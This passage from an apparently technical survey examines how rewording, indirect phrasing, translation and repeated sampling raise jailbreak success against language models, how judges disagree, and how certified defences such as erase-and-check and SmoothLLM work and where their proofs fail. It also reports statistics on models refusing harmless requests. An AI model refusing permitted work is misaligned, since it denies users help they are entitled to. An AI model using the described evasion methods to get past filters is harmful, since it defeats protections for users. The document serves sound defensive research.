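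The content of a prompt affected the outcome more than its wording did. The association between the type of rewording and the outcome was below 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Larsen found that inconsistent results were also concentrated in certain kinds of request when the wording stayed the same. Of the 112 requests he classed as being about copyrighted text, 89% received the same label in fewer than 16 of 20 runs, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Responses to requests near the limit of what a model will do seem to be sensitive to any change, including a new random draw.

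Some of Heverin's rewordings are not paraphrases. He gave the model a role or made the request hypothetical, which may leave the request intact, but he also changed the amount of detail, added safety restrictions and asked for more conceptual descriptions. Someone who asks for a general description of malware wants something different from someone who asks for the code, so a response that counts as partial compliance with the request for code could be a reasonable answer to the request for a description.

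He also doesn't report what happened when he repeated the original prompts unchanged. Suppose the model complies with a prompt 5% of the time, however it is worded. The prompt has a 95% chance of passing the initial check for refusal, and the model then has a 72% chance of complying at least once in 25 further tries. The prompt would look unstable under rewording even though the wording had no effect. Some of the 18 prompts for GPT-4o and 21 for GPT-4.1 may be like this.

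### Softer wording of the same request

The rewordings discussed so far had no consistent direction, but Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, deliberately varied how openly a prompt states its aim. He prepared three versions of each of 647 harmful requests from three test sets. The indirect version implies the aim, the direct version states it plainly, and the blunt version states it without any softening. Two language models checked that the versions made the same request and were correctly ordered by directness. Two people confirmed both points, though they had more trouble telling direct from blunt.

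He then sampled eight responses to each version from Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight Google model, and counted a request as answered if at least one response complied.

| Version | Requests answered | Share of 647 |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, before any rewriting | 60 | 9.3% |
| Indirect | 340 | 52.6% |
| Direct | 71 | 11.0% |
| Blunt | 12 | 1.9% |

An indirect request may be milder than the original and deserve an answer, so Karne had the responses graded as answers to the original request. Of the 344 requests that the model refused in the blunt version and answered in a softer one, 297 (86%) drew at least one response that two separate graders both considered harmful. The main results also held for a second model, Qwen3-32B.

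These findings seem to contradict the table from Zhou and colleagues, in which indirect questions lowered the failure rate of DeepSeek-V3 from 18.9% to 6.8%. The experiments used different models and different rewordings, and nearly a fifth of the indirect questions in the Zhou experiment lost their intent. How each experiment counts failures may matter as much. If a rewording raises the chance of compliance from 1% to 10%, the chance of at least one compliant response in eight rises from 8% to 57%. The greedy response could still be a refusal in both cases, in which case an experiment with one response at temperature 0 would find no change, while one with eight samples would find a large change. Nobody has run both procedures on the same prompts.

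When ε is small, a rise from 1% to 10% matters a great deal, but eight samples are far too few to establish that the blunt version is safe. By the Clopper-Pearson method, eight refusals out of eight are compatible with a harm probability of up to 0.37. Karne's experiment therefore shows that softening raises compliance on most of these requests, but it does not establish how low the harm probability was before softening.

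Karne recounts that Zeng and colleagues raised compliance with persuasive paraphrases in 2024, and that Andriushchenko and Flammarion did so with requests in the past tense in 2025. Karne also notes that Xie and colleagues included five persuasive variants in SORRY-Bench, a test set for refusals, in 2025. In 2023, Yong and colleagues reported a success rate of about 79% against GPT-4 when they translated AdvBench requests into languages with little training data. Zhou and colleagues found much smaller effects from translation, which they attribute partly to better training since then and partly to their check on intent, which the earlier work lacked. But they tested only Chinese, which is well represented in training data, so their results can't show that the weakness in languages with less data has gone.

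### Fewer refusals don't always mean more harm

A model can refuse less often without giving unsafe responses more often. In the experiment with five forms, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 71.4% of the requests in English and 58.6% in Chinese. Its rate of unsafe responses was also lower in Chinese, at 7.8% compared with 14.9% in English. In Chinese it more often neither refused nor helped.

*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports the same separation between refusals and harmful responses for five Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Word substitutions in harmful prompts reduced the refusal rate by 7.6 to 19.5 percentage points, while the share of responses that a separate model, GuardReasoner-8B, classified as harmful changed by −1.4 to +2.6 points. For the largest model, refusals fell by 7.6 points and harmful responses rose by 0.4.

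If a study measured only refusal, all of this would count as a loss of safety, although little of it raised the rate of harmful responses. Karne's results show that the refusal rate and the rate of harmful responses can also change together. A change in the refusal rate after rewording is therefore a reason to check the responses, but it doesn't show whether they are harmful.

### Harmless requests flip as well

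If rewording makes a model's behaviour unstable in general, it should also cause some unjustified refusals. Zhou and colleagues tested this with XSTest's 250 safe prompts, which are harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. They reworded each prompt in the same four ways and counted the prompts that a model answered in their original form but refused in at least one reworded form.

| Model | Harmful requests newly unsafe | Harmless requests newly refused |
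|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.2% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 7.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.4% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.2% | 18.0% |

For Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, new over-refusals were more than twice as common as new unsafe responses. The two sets of requests cover different topics, and XSTest consists of deliberately awkward cases, so we can't conclude that these models are more erratic on harmless requests in general. But the results are consistent with rewording turning some answers into refusals and some refusals into answers. Making the models more likely to refuse would prevent some of the new unsafe responses but increase refusals of harmless requests.

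Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) built a larger collection for studying this, ParaGuard, in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* They took 2,000 borderline but harmless prompts from three existing datasets and generated five paraphrases of each. About 10,000 prompts remained after filters for similarity, rewriting and apparent risk. The similarity filter required a cosine similarity of at least 0.6, about the same lenient cut-off that Casadio and colleagues used.

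Their measures begin with a prompt r that the model refuses. They find the five most similar prompts that the model accepts, and for each accepted prompt a they compute a confusion score:

CS(a, r) = 0.4 × drift + 0.1 × probability shift + 0.5 × perplexity contrast.

Drift is the average cosine distance between the token vectors at matching positions in the two prompts. Probability shift is the average difference between the probabilities the model gives to those tokens. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the model, and the contrast is the difference in perplexity between the prompts, rescaled between 0 and 1. The Confusion Index of r is the average of its five scores. The Confusion Rate is the share of refused prompts with an index of at least 0.75. The Confusion Depth is the standard deviation of the index over refused prompts.

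| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Average Confusion Index | Confusion Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.1% | 0.748 | 47.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 0.737 | 40.9% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8% | 0.715 | 20.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.9% | 0.683 | 2.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.670 | 0.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 6.3% | 0.754 | 41.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% | 0.695 | 6.1% |
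| o3 | 8.2% | 0.743 | 29.7% |

Anonto and colleagues point out that Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refuse the same share of prompts but have Confusion Rates of 40.9% and 0.4%. They conclude that Mistral's refusals are far less consistent. Much of this contrast comes from the threshold. The two models' averages differ by only 0.067, but the threshold of 0.75 is a third of a standard deviation above Mistral's average and more than two standard deviations above Qwen's. The researchers chose the threshold and the weights by searching over possible values, and a different threshold could have given a much smaller contrast.

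The Confusion Rate also doesn't measure the share of requests on which a model contradicts itself, because the accepted neighbours can come from anywhere in the collection and needn't be paraphrases of r. The score increases as two prompts differ more, so a refused prompt with no close accepted neighbour can score high. This may partly explain the high rate for Llama 2 13B, which accepted only 4,054 prompts, compared with 10,224 for Qwen 3 8B, leaving fewer candidates near any refused prompt. A more direct measure would be the share of paraphrase groups in which a model answers some versions and refuses others, and ParaGuard is well suited to it.

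### Alarming vocabulary in legitimate work

Defenders of computer networks use the same words as attackers, so their requests help test whether models respond to vocabulary or purpose. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale et al., 2026) studied 2,390 prompts that student teams wrote while defending live systems in a competition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B refused 12.2% of them overall. They refused 30.5% of the prompts that contained at least one of 11 security terms, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest.

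The researchers describe the second group as "semantically equivalent", but its prompts are different and concern different tasks. A student who mentions an exploit is more likely to be analysing an attack than reading a log file, and the models refused 34.3% of the requests about malware and none of those about log analysis. The comparison therefore shows an association between vocabulary and refusal, but can't establish whether the wording or the task caused the refusals. The overall rate also implies that only about 120 prompts contained one of the terms.

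In one comparison that does involve rewriting, a language model removed statements of authorisation, such as membership of the defending team, while keeping the technical request. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, which is surprising because such statements ought to make a request more acceptable. However, Campbell and colleagues write that they rephrased the refused prompts. If they reran only those, the rate could only fall, and some of the decrease would have occurred even with the wording unchanged. Rerunning the accepted prompts as well would avoid this problem.

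Their analysis of refusals is more informative about neighbourhoods. They represented the prompts as vectors and looked at the ten nearest neighbours of each refused prompt. The models refused 32.7% of these neighbours, compared with 12.3% of the neighbours of accepted prompts. Refusals therefore cluster by meaning or topic, but the models answered about two-thirds of the prompts closest to a refused one.

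All these refusal rates are probably too high, because the researchers detected refusals by searching for typical phrases. In a sample of 200 responses, this method classified 50% as refusals, while human annotators classified 35% as refusals.

### How the judge changes the rates

The choice of judging method can affect the results more than the rewording does. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated 50 harmful requests into four languages with little training data and sent them to three small open-weight models. They counted an attack as successful if any of the four translations of a request worked. Three judging methods gave very different results.

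| Test | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated requests, three models | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Unchanged requests, 100 responses each, Llama 2 7B | 100% | 80% | 50% |

The first method counts a response as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals. The rubric judge, a Qwen3 model, checks whether the response refuses and how specific and convincing it is. When the researchers read 50 responses from one of the models, Vicuna, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The first method counts these as successes because they contain no refusal, although they give no help. If a test of rewordings in other languages relied on refusal phrases, responses like these would make it show a severe loss of safety.

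Language models used as judges can also disagree often with each other when the label is vague. In *BanglaShield* (2026), a study of prompts in Bangla script, Roman script and mixtures of languages, two judges agreed on whether the model had complied for only 48.2% of 24,267 responses, but agreed on whether it had behaved correctly for 81.9%. They differed mainly in how they treated partial answers and redirections. By contrast, two judges in *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) agreed on compliance for 94.9% of 140 responses. The subject of the request also matters. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models are better at recognising explicit harm such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

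Comparisons within one study often depend less on the choice of judge than the rates themselves do. In *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (2026), the main judge gave compliance rates 13 to 28 percentage points higher than two alternative judges did, but all three ranked the experimental conditions in the same order. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), three additional judges agreed with the main one on 85% to 91% of individual compliance labels, and the defended model's compliance rate was between 2.0% and 2.8% with every judge.

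Errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average, but they cancel less in a flip rate because each one can create or hide a flip. When Larsen ran each of 876 unchanged prompts 20 times on Llama 3.1 8B, one judge's labels varied across the 20 responses for 32.0% of the prompts, and another judge's varied for 27.3%.

### How repeated sampling changes the rates

The prompts in the second row of the last table were not reworded. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of the 50 requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times at temperature 0.8. With one response per request, all three judging methods gave a success rate of 0%. With 100 responses, even the strictest method found at least one success for half of the requests. The researchers read the responses informally and put the figure at about 42%, because some of the responses were incoherent. If each response has a 0.7% chance of being harmful, the chance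 of at least one harmful response in 100 is about 50%.

This makes many results on rewording hard to interpret. An experiment that tries the original prompt once and 25 rewordings once each gives the model 25 more chances to fail, so any extra failures may come from the additional attempts rather than the wording. A fairer design would draw 25 responses to the original and one to each rewording. With more computing power, a tester could draw thousands of responses to every wording and compare the estimates of p(x) directly. Angell and colleagues' importance sampling makes this comparison feasible for open-weight models, and their estimates for reworded requests are evidence that wording can matter.

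## What do certificates against suffixes and small edits prove?

Unlike a test of selected rewordings, a certificate gives a proven bound for every prompt in a stated set. Several groups have certified defences against short additions and small edits, mainly to stop adversarial suffixes, which attackers append to harmful requests.

In 2023, Zou and colleagues automated the search for such suffixes. Attackers could then produce new suffixes at will, and a single suffix could work for several requests and models (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023, *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*). With only 20 added tokens, the attack succeeded up to 84% of the time against models whose weights the attackers couldn't see, such as GPT-3.5.

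Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, later ran the same attack on three undefended open-weight models, using 50 harmful requests. Vicuna-7B refused none, Llama-3-8B refused 34% and Llama-2-7B refused 48%. With a stronger search, none of the three refused any requests. The judge only checked for refusal phrases, so some responses counted as non-refusals may have been harmless. The newest of these models dates from 2024, so the figures don't measure how well 2026 models resist suffixes.

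### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues' defence relies on a filter that labels each prompt harmful or safe before it reaches the model. A filter alone isn't enough, because attackers can also search for suffixes that make it label harmful prompts safe. In one of the researchers' tests, adding 12 tokens reduced a filter's detection rate to zero.

Erase-and-check runs a safety filter on several versions of a prompt. The defender chooses a maximum suffix length d. The filter checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until d tokens are gone. If the filter labels any of these versions harmful, erase-and-check labels the whole prompt harmful.

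Suppose every word is one token and someone appends two gibberish tokens, s₁ and s₂, to the request "Forge a certificate", making a five-token prompt. With d = 3, the filter checks up to four versions (the verdicts are invented).

| Tokens erased | Version | Filter's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Forge a certificate s₁ s₂ | safe |
| 1 | Forge a certificate s₁ | safe |
| 2 | Forge a certificate | harmful |
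| 3 | Forge a | not needed |

The suffix causes the filter to label the first two versions safe. The third version is the original request, which the filter labels harmful, so erase-and-check labels the five-token prompt harmful.

In general, let P be a request that the filter labels harmful, and let s be any suffix of at most d tokens. Erasing as many tokens as s contains leaves P. Erase-and-check therefore returns "harmful" when it reaches P, if it hasn't already.

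This argument does not depend on what s contains, so it holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the filter. With d = 20, at most 21 runs of the filter cover every possible suffix of up to 20 tokens.

If the filter's verdicts are partly random, the same reasoning gives

Pr(erase-and-check flags P + s) ≥ Pr(the filter flags P).

A tester can therefore find the certified detection rate on a set of requests by running the filter on the plain requests, without any attacks. Kumar and colleagues tried two filters on AdvBench. Llama 2, instructed to classify prompts, detected 92% of 520 requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task, detected all 120 of its test requests. By the Clopper-Pearson method, 120 out of 120 is compatible with a true rate as low as 97%. The training requests also came from AdvBench, so the rate on requests from other sources could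 be even lower.

### False alarms and the cost of checking

Each additional check gives the filter another chance to mislabel a harmless prompt. This effect was small in the suffix experiments. With d as high as 30, erase-and-check still labelled more than 97% of 520 harmless prompts as safe when it used Llama 2, and more than 98% of 120 when it used DistilBERT.

ChatGPT wrote these harmless prompts, and they may include few of the hardest kind, which become harmful when their last words are erased. For example, erasing the last six words of "Write a fake doctor's note for a character in my play" leaves "Write a fake doctor's note". If the filter rightly flags the shorter request and d is at least six, erase-and-check must also flag the longer one. A more accurate filter wouldn't help, because the guarantee covers every short suffix, including those that make a request harmless.

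The computation required depends heavily on where an attacker may add text. Kumar and colleagues extend the method to a block of text inserted anywhere in the prompt and to single tokens scattered through it. The proof is the same, but the filter has to check every version that could be the original request. The numbers for a 30-token prompt are as follows.

| Where the added tokens may be | Versions to check, d = 6 | Versions to check, d = 20 |
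|---|---|---|
| At the end | 7 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 166 | 411 |
| Scattered anywhere | 768,212 | about 1.05 billion |

On one A100 GPU, the DistilBERT version averaged 0.30 seconds per prompt for inserted blocks of up to 30 tokens, but 28 seconds for six scattered tokens. With the slower Llama 2 filter, the researchers tested only up to 12 tokens in a block and three scattered tokens. Llama 2 raised more false alarms on inserted blocks than on suffixes, as we would expect, because blocks require many more checks.

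A defender can save time by checking only some of the shortened prompts. In a test on adversarial suffixes of up to 20 tokens, checking a random 30% of them detected more than 90% of the attacks. But the original request might not be among the prompts checked, so this shortcut has no certificate.

### SmoothLLM and the majority vote

Erase-and-check tries to recover the original request. SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, tries to damage the suffix instead. It is a form of smoothing, and it works in three steps:

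1. Make N copies of the prompt and change a fixed share of the characters in each copy at random.
2. Run the model on every copy and have a judge label each response harmful or harmless.
3. Take a majority vote, and return one of the responses that agree with the result.

A few random changes may stop an adversarial suffix from working but usually leave the request readable, so the model should recognise and refuse it.

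Let a be the probability that the response to one altered copy is harmless. If the copies are independent, and a tie counts as a success for the defence, then

Pr(the defence succeeds) = Σ C(N, t) aᵗ (1 − a)ᴺ⁻ᵗ,

where t runs from N/2, rounded up, to N. Here C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies from N. With N = 5 and a = 0.8, the defence succeeds if three, four or five responses are harmless. These cases have probabilities of 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328, so the total is about 0.94.

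When a is above one half, more copies make the defence more likely to succeed, but each copy requires another run of the model. With a = 0.8, it takes 28 copies to bring the probability of failure below 0.0001. When a is below one half, the vote makes a harmful response more likely than it would be with a single copy. With a = 0.2, the defence succeeds with probability 0.06 using five copies, compared with 0.2 using one.

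The formula becomes a certificate only if we have a lower bound on a. Robey and colleagues get one by assuming the suffix is k-unstable, meaning the attack fails with every suffix that differs from the original in at least k characters. An altered copy is then safe whenever at least k of the random changes fall within the suffix.

If a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and SmoothLLM changes 24 characters at random, an average of ten changes fall within the suffix. The probability that at least eight do is 0.863, so a is at least 0.863 for an 8-unstable suffix. With five copies, the defence then succeeds with a probability of at least 0.979.

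### Why attacks may survive the changes

The k-unstable assumption is hard to believe as stated. If two working suffixes for the same request have the same length and differ in k or more characters, neither is k-unstable. Such pairs probably exist, because automated searches can produce many suffixes. They violate the assumption even though random changes would almost never turn one suffix into the other.

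It also fails in experiments. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how often attacks on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B still worked after random changes to the suffix. The success rate fell quickly with the first few changes and then levelled off above zero.

They therefore replace the assumption with a weaker one. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if, after at least k of its characters have changed, the attack works with probability at most ε. Since ε is a tolerance on harm here, we write u for this probability instead. The bound on a becomes

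a ≥ (1 − u) × Pr(at least k changes fall within the suffix).

In the example with k = 8, setting u = 0.05 lowers the bound on a from 0.863 to 0.820 and the certified probability of success with five copies from 0.979 to 0.956.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate u by fitting a curve to their measurements. For Llama 2 with characters changed independently, the attack's success rate after k changes is about

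0.292 × exp(−0.376k) + 0.013.

At k = 6, this is 0.044, so they use k = 6 and u = 0.05. They conclude that ten copies are typically enough for a 95% guarantee, though by their formula even three would give 98.6%.

These figures depend on the model, the type of attack and the way SmoothLLM changes the characters, as Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge. A more basic problem is that the definition concerns one particular suffix, while the fitted curve averages over attacks on many prompts. Suppose that 5% of suffixes survive every change and the other 95% never do. The average survival rate is 5%, but the vote always fails against the suffixes that survive, however many copies it uses. The defence would then succeed against 95% of suffixes, whereas the formula gives 99.998% for ten copies.

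The average also seems to include attacks that didn't work even before any changes. Extending the curve to k = 0 gives a success rate of only 0.305. If the attacks that still worked after six changes were all among those that worked before, about 14% of the working attacks survived, nearly three times the value of u that the certificate uses.

Finally, the certificate assumes that attackers don't adapt their suffixes to the random changes. In Chen and colleagues' tests, an attack designed around the whole defence got past SmoothLLM on 32% to 38% of the requests, depending on the model. A value of u measured on ordinary suffixes doesn't apply to suffixes like these.

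### Attacks written in natural language

Kumarappan and Mehrotra say their framework also covers semantic attacks. Their example is PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until another model complies. In their experiments, PAIR attacks generally survived more character changes than gibberish suffixes did, and their success rate levelled off at a higher value. This makes sense, because a persuasive sentence with a few typos is still persuasive.

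They suggest requiring more changes or using more copies against PAIR. More copies help only if most altered copies get a harmless response, which may not happen with a rewording that the model readily answers. It's also unclear how the formula applies, because it divides a prompt into a request and a suffix, while PAIR can rewrite the request itself.

Even with a reliable value of u, the certificate would cover only random character changes to one PAIR prompt. A defender would need a new estimate for a second PAIR prompt, even one for the same request. Kumarappan and Mehrotra leave semantic changes for future work.

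### Certificates for token and word substitutions

SmoothLLM's certificate depends on an assumption about attacks. Other smoothing methods try to avoid that assumption by bounding how much any change of a given size could affect the vote. Chen and colleagues derive worst-case bounds for detectors that run on randomly altered prompts. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) smooths a classifier by replacing words with synonyms. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called Certified Semantic Smoothing. The table gives the average number of substitutions that each is reported to withstand.

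| Method | Changes covered | What stays the same | Model | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bounds, whole prompt | token substitutions | verdict "harmful" | GPT-4o | 2.00 |
| Worst-case bounds, suffix setting | token substitutions after the first ten tokens | verdict "harmful" | Llama-3-8B | 6.57 |
| CluCERT | word substitutions | label or numerical answer | GPT-3.5 | 1.58 (film reviews), 3.51 (news), 1.16 (maths) |
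| Certified Semantic Smoothing, 70% of tokens kept | token substitutions in the user's text | decision to refuse | Llama-3-8B | 14.6 (against one attack) |

The radii aren't directly comparable, because the tasks, models and assumptions differ. How far we can trust them also varies a great deal.

#### Worst-case bounds on a detector

In the simplest version of Chen and colleagues' method, the defender hides each token of a prompt x with probability β and runs a detector on what remains. The score g(x) is the share of such altered copies that the detector flags. The system labels x harmful if g(x) is at least a threshold τ.

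Suppose that an attacker replaces d tokens. With probability βᵈ, the random hiding covers all d of them, and the copy looks the same as it would have without the attack. In the worst case, the detector misses every other copy. This gives

g(x′) ≥ g(x) − (1 − βᵈ).

For example, let β = 0.25 and g(x) = 0.99. After two substitutions, the score is still at least 0.99 − 0.9375 = 0.0525, and after three it is at least 0.0056. After four, the bound is negative, so there is no guarantee. If the threshold is below 0.0056, the certified radius is three.

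Chen and colleagues calculate the worst case in general by treating it as a knapsack problem. Each possible altered copy has one probability under the original prompt and another under the attacked one. They assign the detector's correct verdicts to the copies that lose the most probability in the attack, until those copies' total probability under the original prompt reaches g(x). This gives the lowest score for the attacked prompt that is consistent with g(x). If we know nothing about the detector except g(x), no method can prove a better bound.

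The results depend on a very low threshold, τ = 0.000046, which means a prompt counts as harmful if the detector flags at least about one in 22,000 of its altered copies. Since g(x) can't exceed 1, the formula can certify d substitutions only if βᵈ is at least τ. This limits the certified radius to 4 for whole prompts, where β = 0.1, and to 7 for suffixes, where β = 0.25. The average radius for suffixes, 6.57, is close to this limit, so it reflects the choice of β and τ as much as the quality of the detector. When Chen and colleagues raised τ to 0.1 on a set of representative cases, the average certified radius fell to zero.

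Applying a low threshold also takes a lot of computation. A defender would need about 80,000 harmless verdicts in a row to conclude, by the Clopper-Pearson method, that a score is below 0.000046. Chen and colleagues used a million altered copies of each prompt for their certificates. They chose τ by testing harmless prompts from a public benchmark, but note that this doesn't give an independent estimate of the false alarm rate.

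For the suffix result, the defender leaves the first ten tokens alone, adds 20 repetitions of a padding string to the end, and randomly alters everything after the tenth token. The certified radius counts substitutions within that altered region, not the length of the suffix that the system can withstand. As β approaches 1, the defender hides the whole region, so the verdict depends only on the first ten tokens, which makes the radius infinite for detected prompts.

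Chen and colleagues also ask how large a correct detector's radius should be. If removing the information in K tokens would make a request harmless, a detector that is always right can have a radius of at most K − 1. From their own annotations of the 50 requests, they estimate that this limit averages 2.12, close to the 2.00 they certify for GPT-4o. For the fake doctor's note, the limit is zero, because replacing "doctor's" with "wizard's" makes the request harmless. A detector with a certified radius of 1 around that request would have to flag the wizard's note too.

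#### CluCERT

CluCERT has a language model remove the less important words from a text. It then makes 1,000 copies, keeping some of the remaining words in each and replacing the others with synonyms. It groups copies with similar vectors, keeps only the largest group and takes a majority vote on the label. The certificate is supposed to guarantee that the label stays the same when someone changes up to a given number of words in the shortened text. Wang and colleagues report certified radii for film reviews, news topics and maths problems, but none for harmful requests.

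The guarantee relies on an approximation that an attacker could exploit. Suppose a text has ten words and each copy keeps three of them. If an attacker changes one word, 30% of the copies contain the change. In the worst case, all of these copies get the wrong label, so the right label is certain to keep its majority only if more than 80% of the copies had it before the change.

Wang and colleagues instead assume that the copies containing the changed word were right about as often as the rest. The attacker can then remove only 30% of the correct votes, so the right label keeps its majority if at least 71.5% of the copies had it. But an attacker would choose the word that matters most to the label, and copies that keep this word are probably right more often than the others. If 75% of all copies are right, CluCERT would certify the label against one changed word, even though that change could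 reduce the share to 45%.

Discarding copies adds to the problem, because a changed text may produce a different largest group. So CluCERT's radii are better treated as estimates than as proved bounds.

#### Certified Semantic Smoothing

In Certified Semantic Smoothing, "semantic" refers to the user's text, as opposed to the system prompt and formatting. The method leaves those intact, hides a random share of the user's tokens, and takes a majority vote on whether the model would refuse or comply. Cheng and colleagues also train the model on prompts with hidden tokens so that it can still recognise harmful requests. The certificate measures changes to a prompt by the number of tokens substituted, not by whether the meaning stays the same.

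Cheng and colleagues' published proof doesn't support the reported radii. Let ρ be the probability that a copy contains none of the altered tokens. The attacker can take at most 1 − ρ of the votes from the right decision and add at most 1 − ρ to the wrong one, so the right decision needs a lead of more than 2(1 − ρ) to be safe. They derive this condition in their proof, but their theorem states a required lead of only 1 − 2ρ.

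When each copy keeps 70% of the tokens, ρ is 0.3 for a single substitution. The theorem then requires a lead of more than 0.4, but the proof requires more than 1.4, which is impossible because a lead cannot exceed 1. The proof therefore certifies no substitutions in this setting, where Cheng and colleagues report an average of 14.6. If each copy keeps only 30% of the tokens, the proof allows a radius of at most one, compared with the 22.5 they report.

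Even the theorem's weaker condition can't produce a radius of 14.6. It allows at most seven substitutions when 70% of tokens are visible, 100,000 copies all agree, and the confidence is 99.9%, the level Cheng and colleagues use.

They also report that their defence reduced the success rate of a suffix attack on Llama-3-8B from 84.2% to 1.2%. The mistake in the theorem doesn't affect this result, but the result is evidence about the attack they tested and doesn't guarantee protection against others.

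#### Taking the size of each substitution into account

In all these radii, replacing a word counts as one change, whether the new word is a near-synonym or unrelated. *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* (2026) proposes a finer measure. Its method selects a random subset of tokens and adds random noise to their vectors. The certificate then depends on how many tokens an attacker changes and how far the changes move the vectors. To handle suffixes, the method pads the prompt to a fixed length with dummy tokens, so that adding a suffix means replacing some of the padding.

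This could better account for small changes in wording, such as replacing "doctor's" with "physician's". But the distance between two tokens' vectors doesn't determine whether two prompts make the same request, and a free rewording usually changes many tokens and their order. Like the other certificates, this one covers a paraphrase only if the paraphrase falls within the permitted changes.

### Guarantees about the filter and about the model

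None of these certificates bounds the harm probability p(x) of the underlying model. The erase-and-check certificate and the bounds from Chen and colleagues apply to the verdict of a filter or detector. SmoothLLM's certificate applies to a system that runs the model several times and takes a vote, and it depends on the accuracy of the judge that labels the responses. None of the certificates covers an open-weight model run without these additions.

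A guarantee about a filter can still give a bound for a product that uses it. If the product refuses every prompt that the filter flags, a harmful response requires the filter to let the prompt through. So

harm probability of the product on x′ ≤ Pr(the filter passes x′).

If a filter is deterministic and flags P, a product that uses erase-and-check has zero probability of harm on P followed by any suffix of up to d tokens. This is worst-case robustness over the suffix neighbourhood. The guarantee is weaker if the filter's verdicts are random. For example, if it flags P with probability 0.92, the certificate only bounds the probability of harm on P with a suffix by 0.08, which is 800 times a tolerance of 0.0001. The model may well refuse some of the prompts that the filter misses, but we can't tell how many from the certificate.

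### A new wording needs its own verdict

Let P be the request for a fake doctor's note, and let P′ be the request to forge a medical certificate. If the filter flags P, erase-and-check will also flag P with any short suffix, because erasing the suffix leaves P. But erasing tokens from P′ never produces P, so the guarantee for P does not extend to P′.

If the filter also flags P′, a second certificate covers P′ and its suffixes. If it doesn't, P′ can get through without a suffix. A defender can therefore extend the guarantee to a list of paraphrases by checking that the filter flags each one, but other wordings remain uncovered.

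Like a model, a filter may fail on different requests in different wordings. For example, a filter might have a certified detection rate for suffixes of 92% in each of five wordings. If it misses 8% of requests in each wording, and never the same request twice, it catches all five wordings of only 60% of the requests.

Certificates for substitutions have the same limit, and a larger radius wouldn't remove it. An edit neighbourhood of P wide enough to include P′ also includes every prompt of up to 17 words. A filter correctly certified over that neighbourhood would have to flag all of them, including harmless ones such as "How do I ask my boss for a day off?"

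## What can be certified about paraphrases themselves?

Edit distance is a poor measure of meaning, so a certificate for paraphrases has to describe them another way. One approach researchers have tried is to describe the region of a model's representation space where harmful texts lie, then try to prove something about the whole region. The other approach describes a distribution of prompts and proves something about random draws from it.

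### Boxes around harmful representations

Many guard models consist of a transformer and a small classification head. The transformer turns a text into a vector h, its final hidden state, and the head turns h into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a list of weights, one per coordinate, and b is a constant. The guard flags the text if the score is above a threshold τ.

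Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, verify only the head. This avoids having to bound the transformer's output, the hardest part of the problem, because the bounds become looser with every layer. They run known harmful texts through the guard, collect the resulting vectors and take the smallest box that contains them. Then they check whether every point in the box scores above τ.

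The check is exact and fast. Since σ always increases with z, the lowest score in the box occurs where w · h + b is lowest, and each coordinate contributes to that sum separately. If the box runs from lᵢ to uᵢ in coordinate i, the lowest value is

z_min = b + Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ).

The minimum value of z over the box, z_min, occurs at the corner where each coordinate with a positive weight is at its lower limit and each coordinate with a negative weight is at its upper limit. If σ(z_min) is above τ, the guard flags every point in the box.

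Suppose that each vector has two coordinates and that w = (2, −1), b = −0.5 and τ = 0.5. Three wordings of the request for a fake doctor's note have these invented vectors.

| Point | Vector | z | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| Wording 2 | (1.0, 0.6) | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| Wording 3 | (1.5, 1.0) | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Worst corner of the box | (0.5, 1.0) | −0.5 | 0.38 |

The guard flags all three wordings, but the box fails because the guard would label its worst corner harmless. That corner combines the first coordinate of wording 1 with the second coordinate of wording 3, and may not be the vector of any text.

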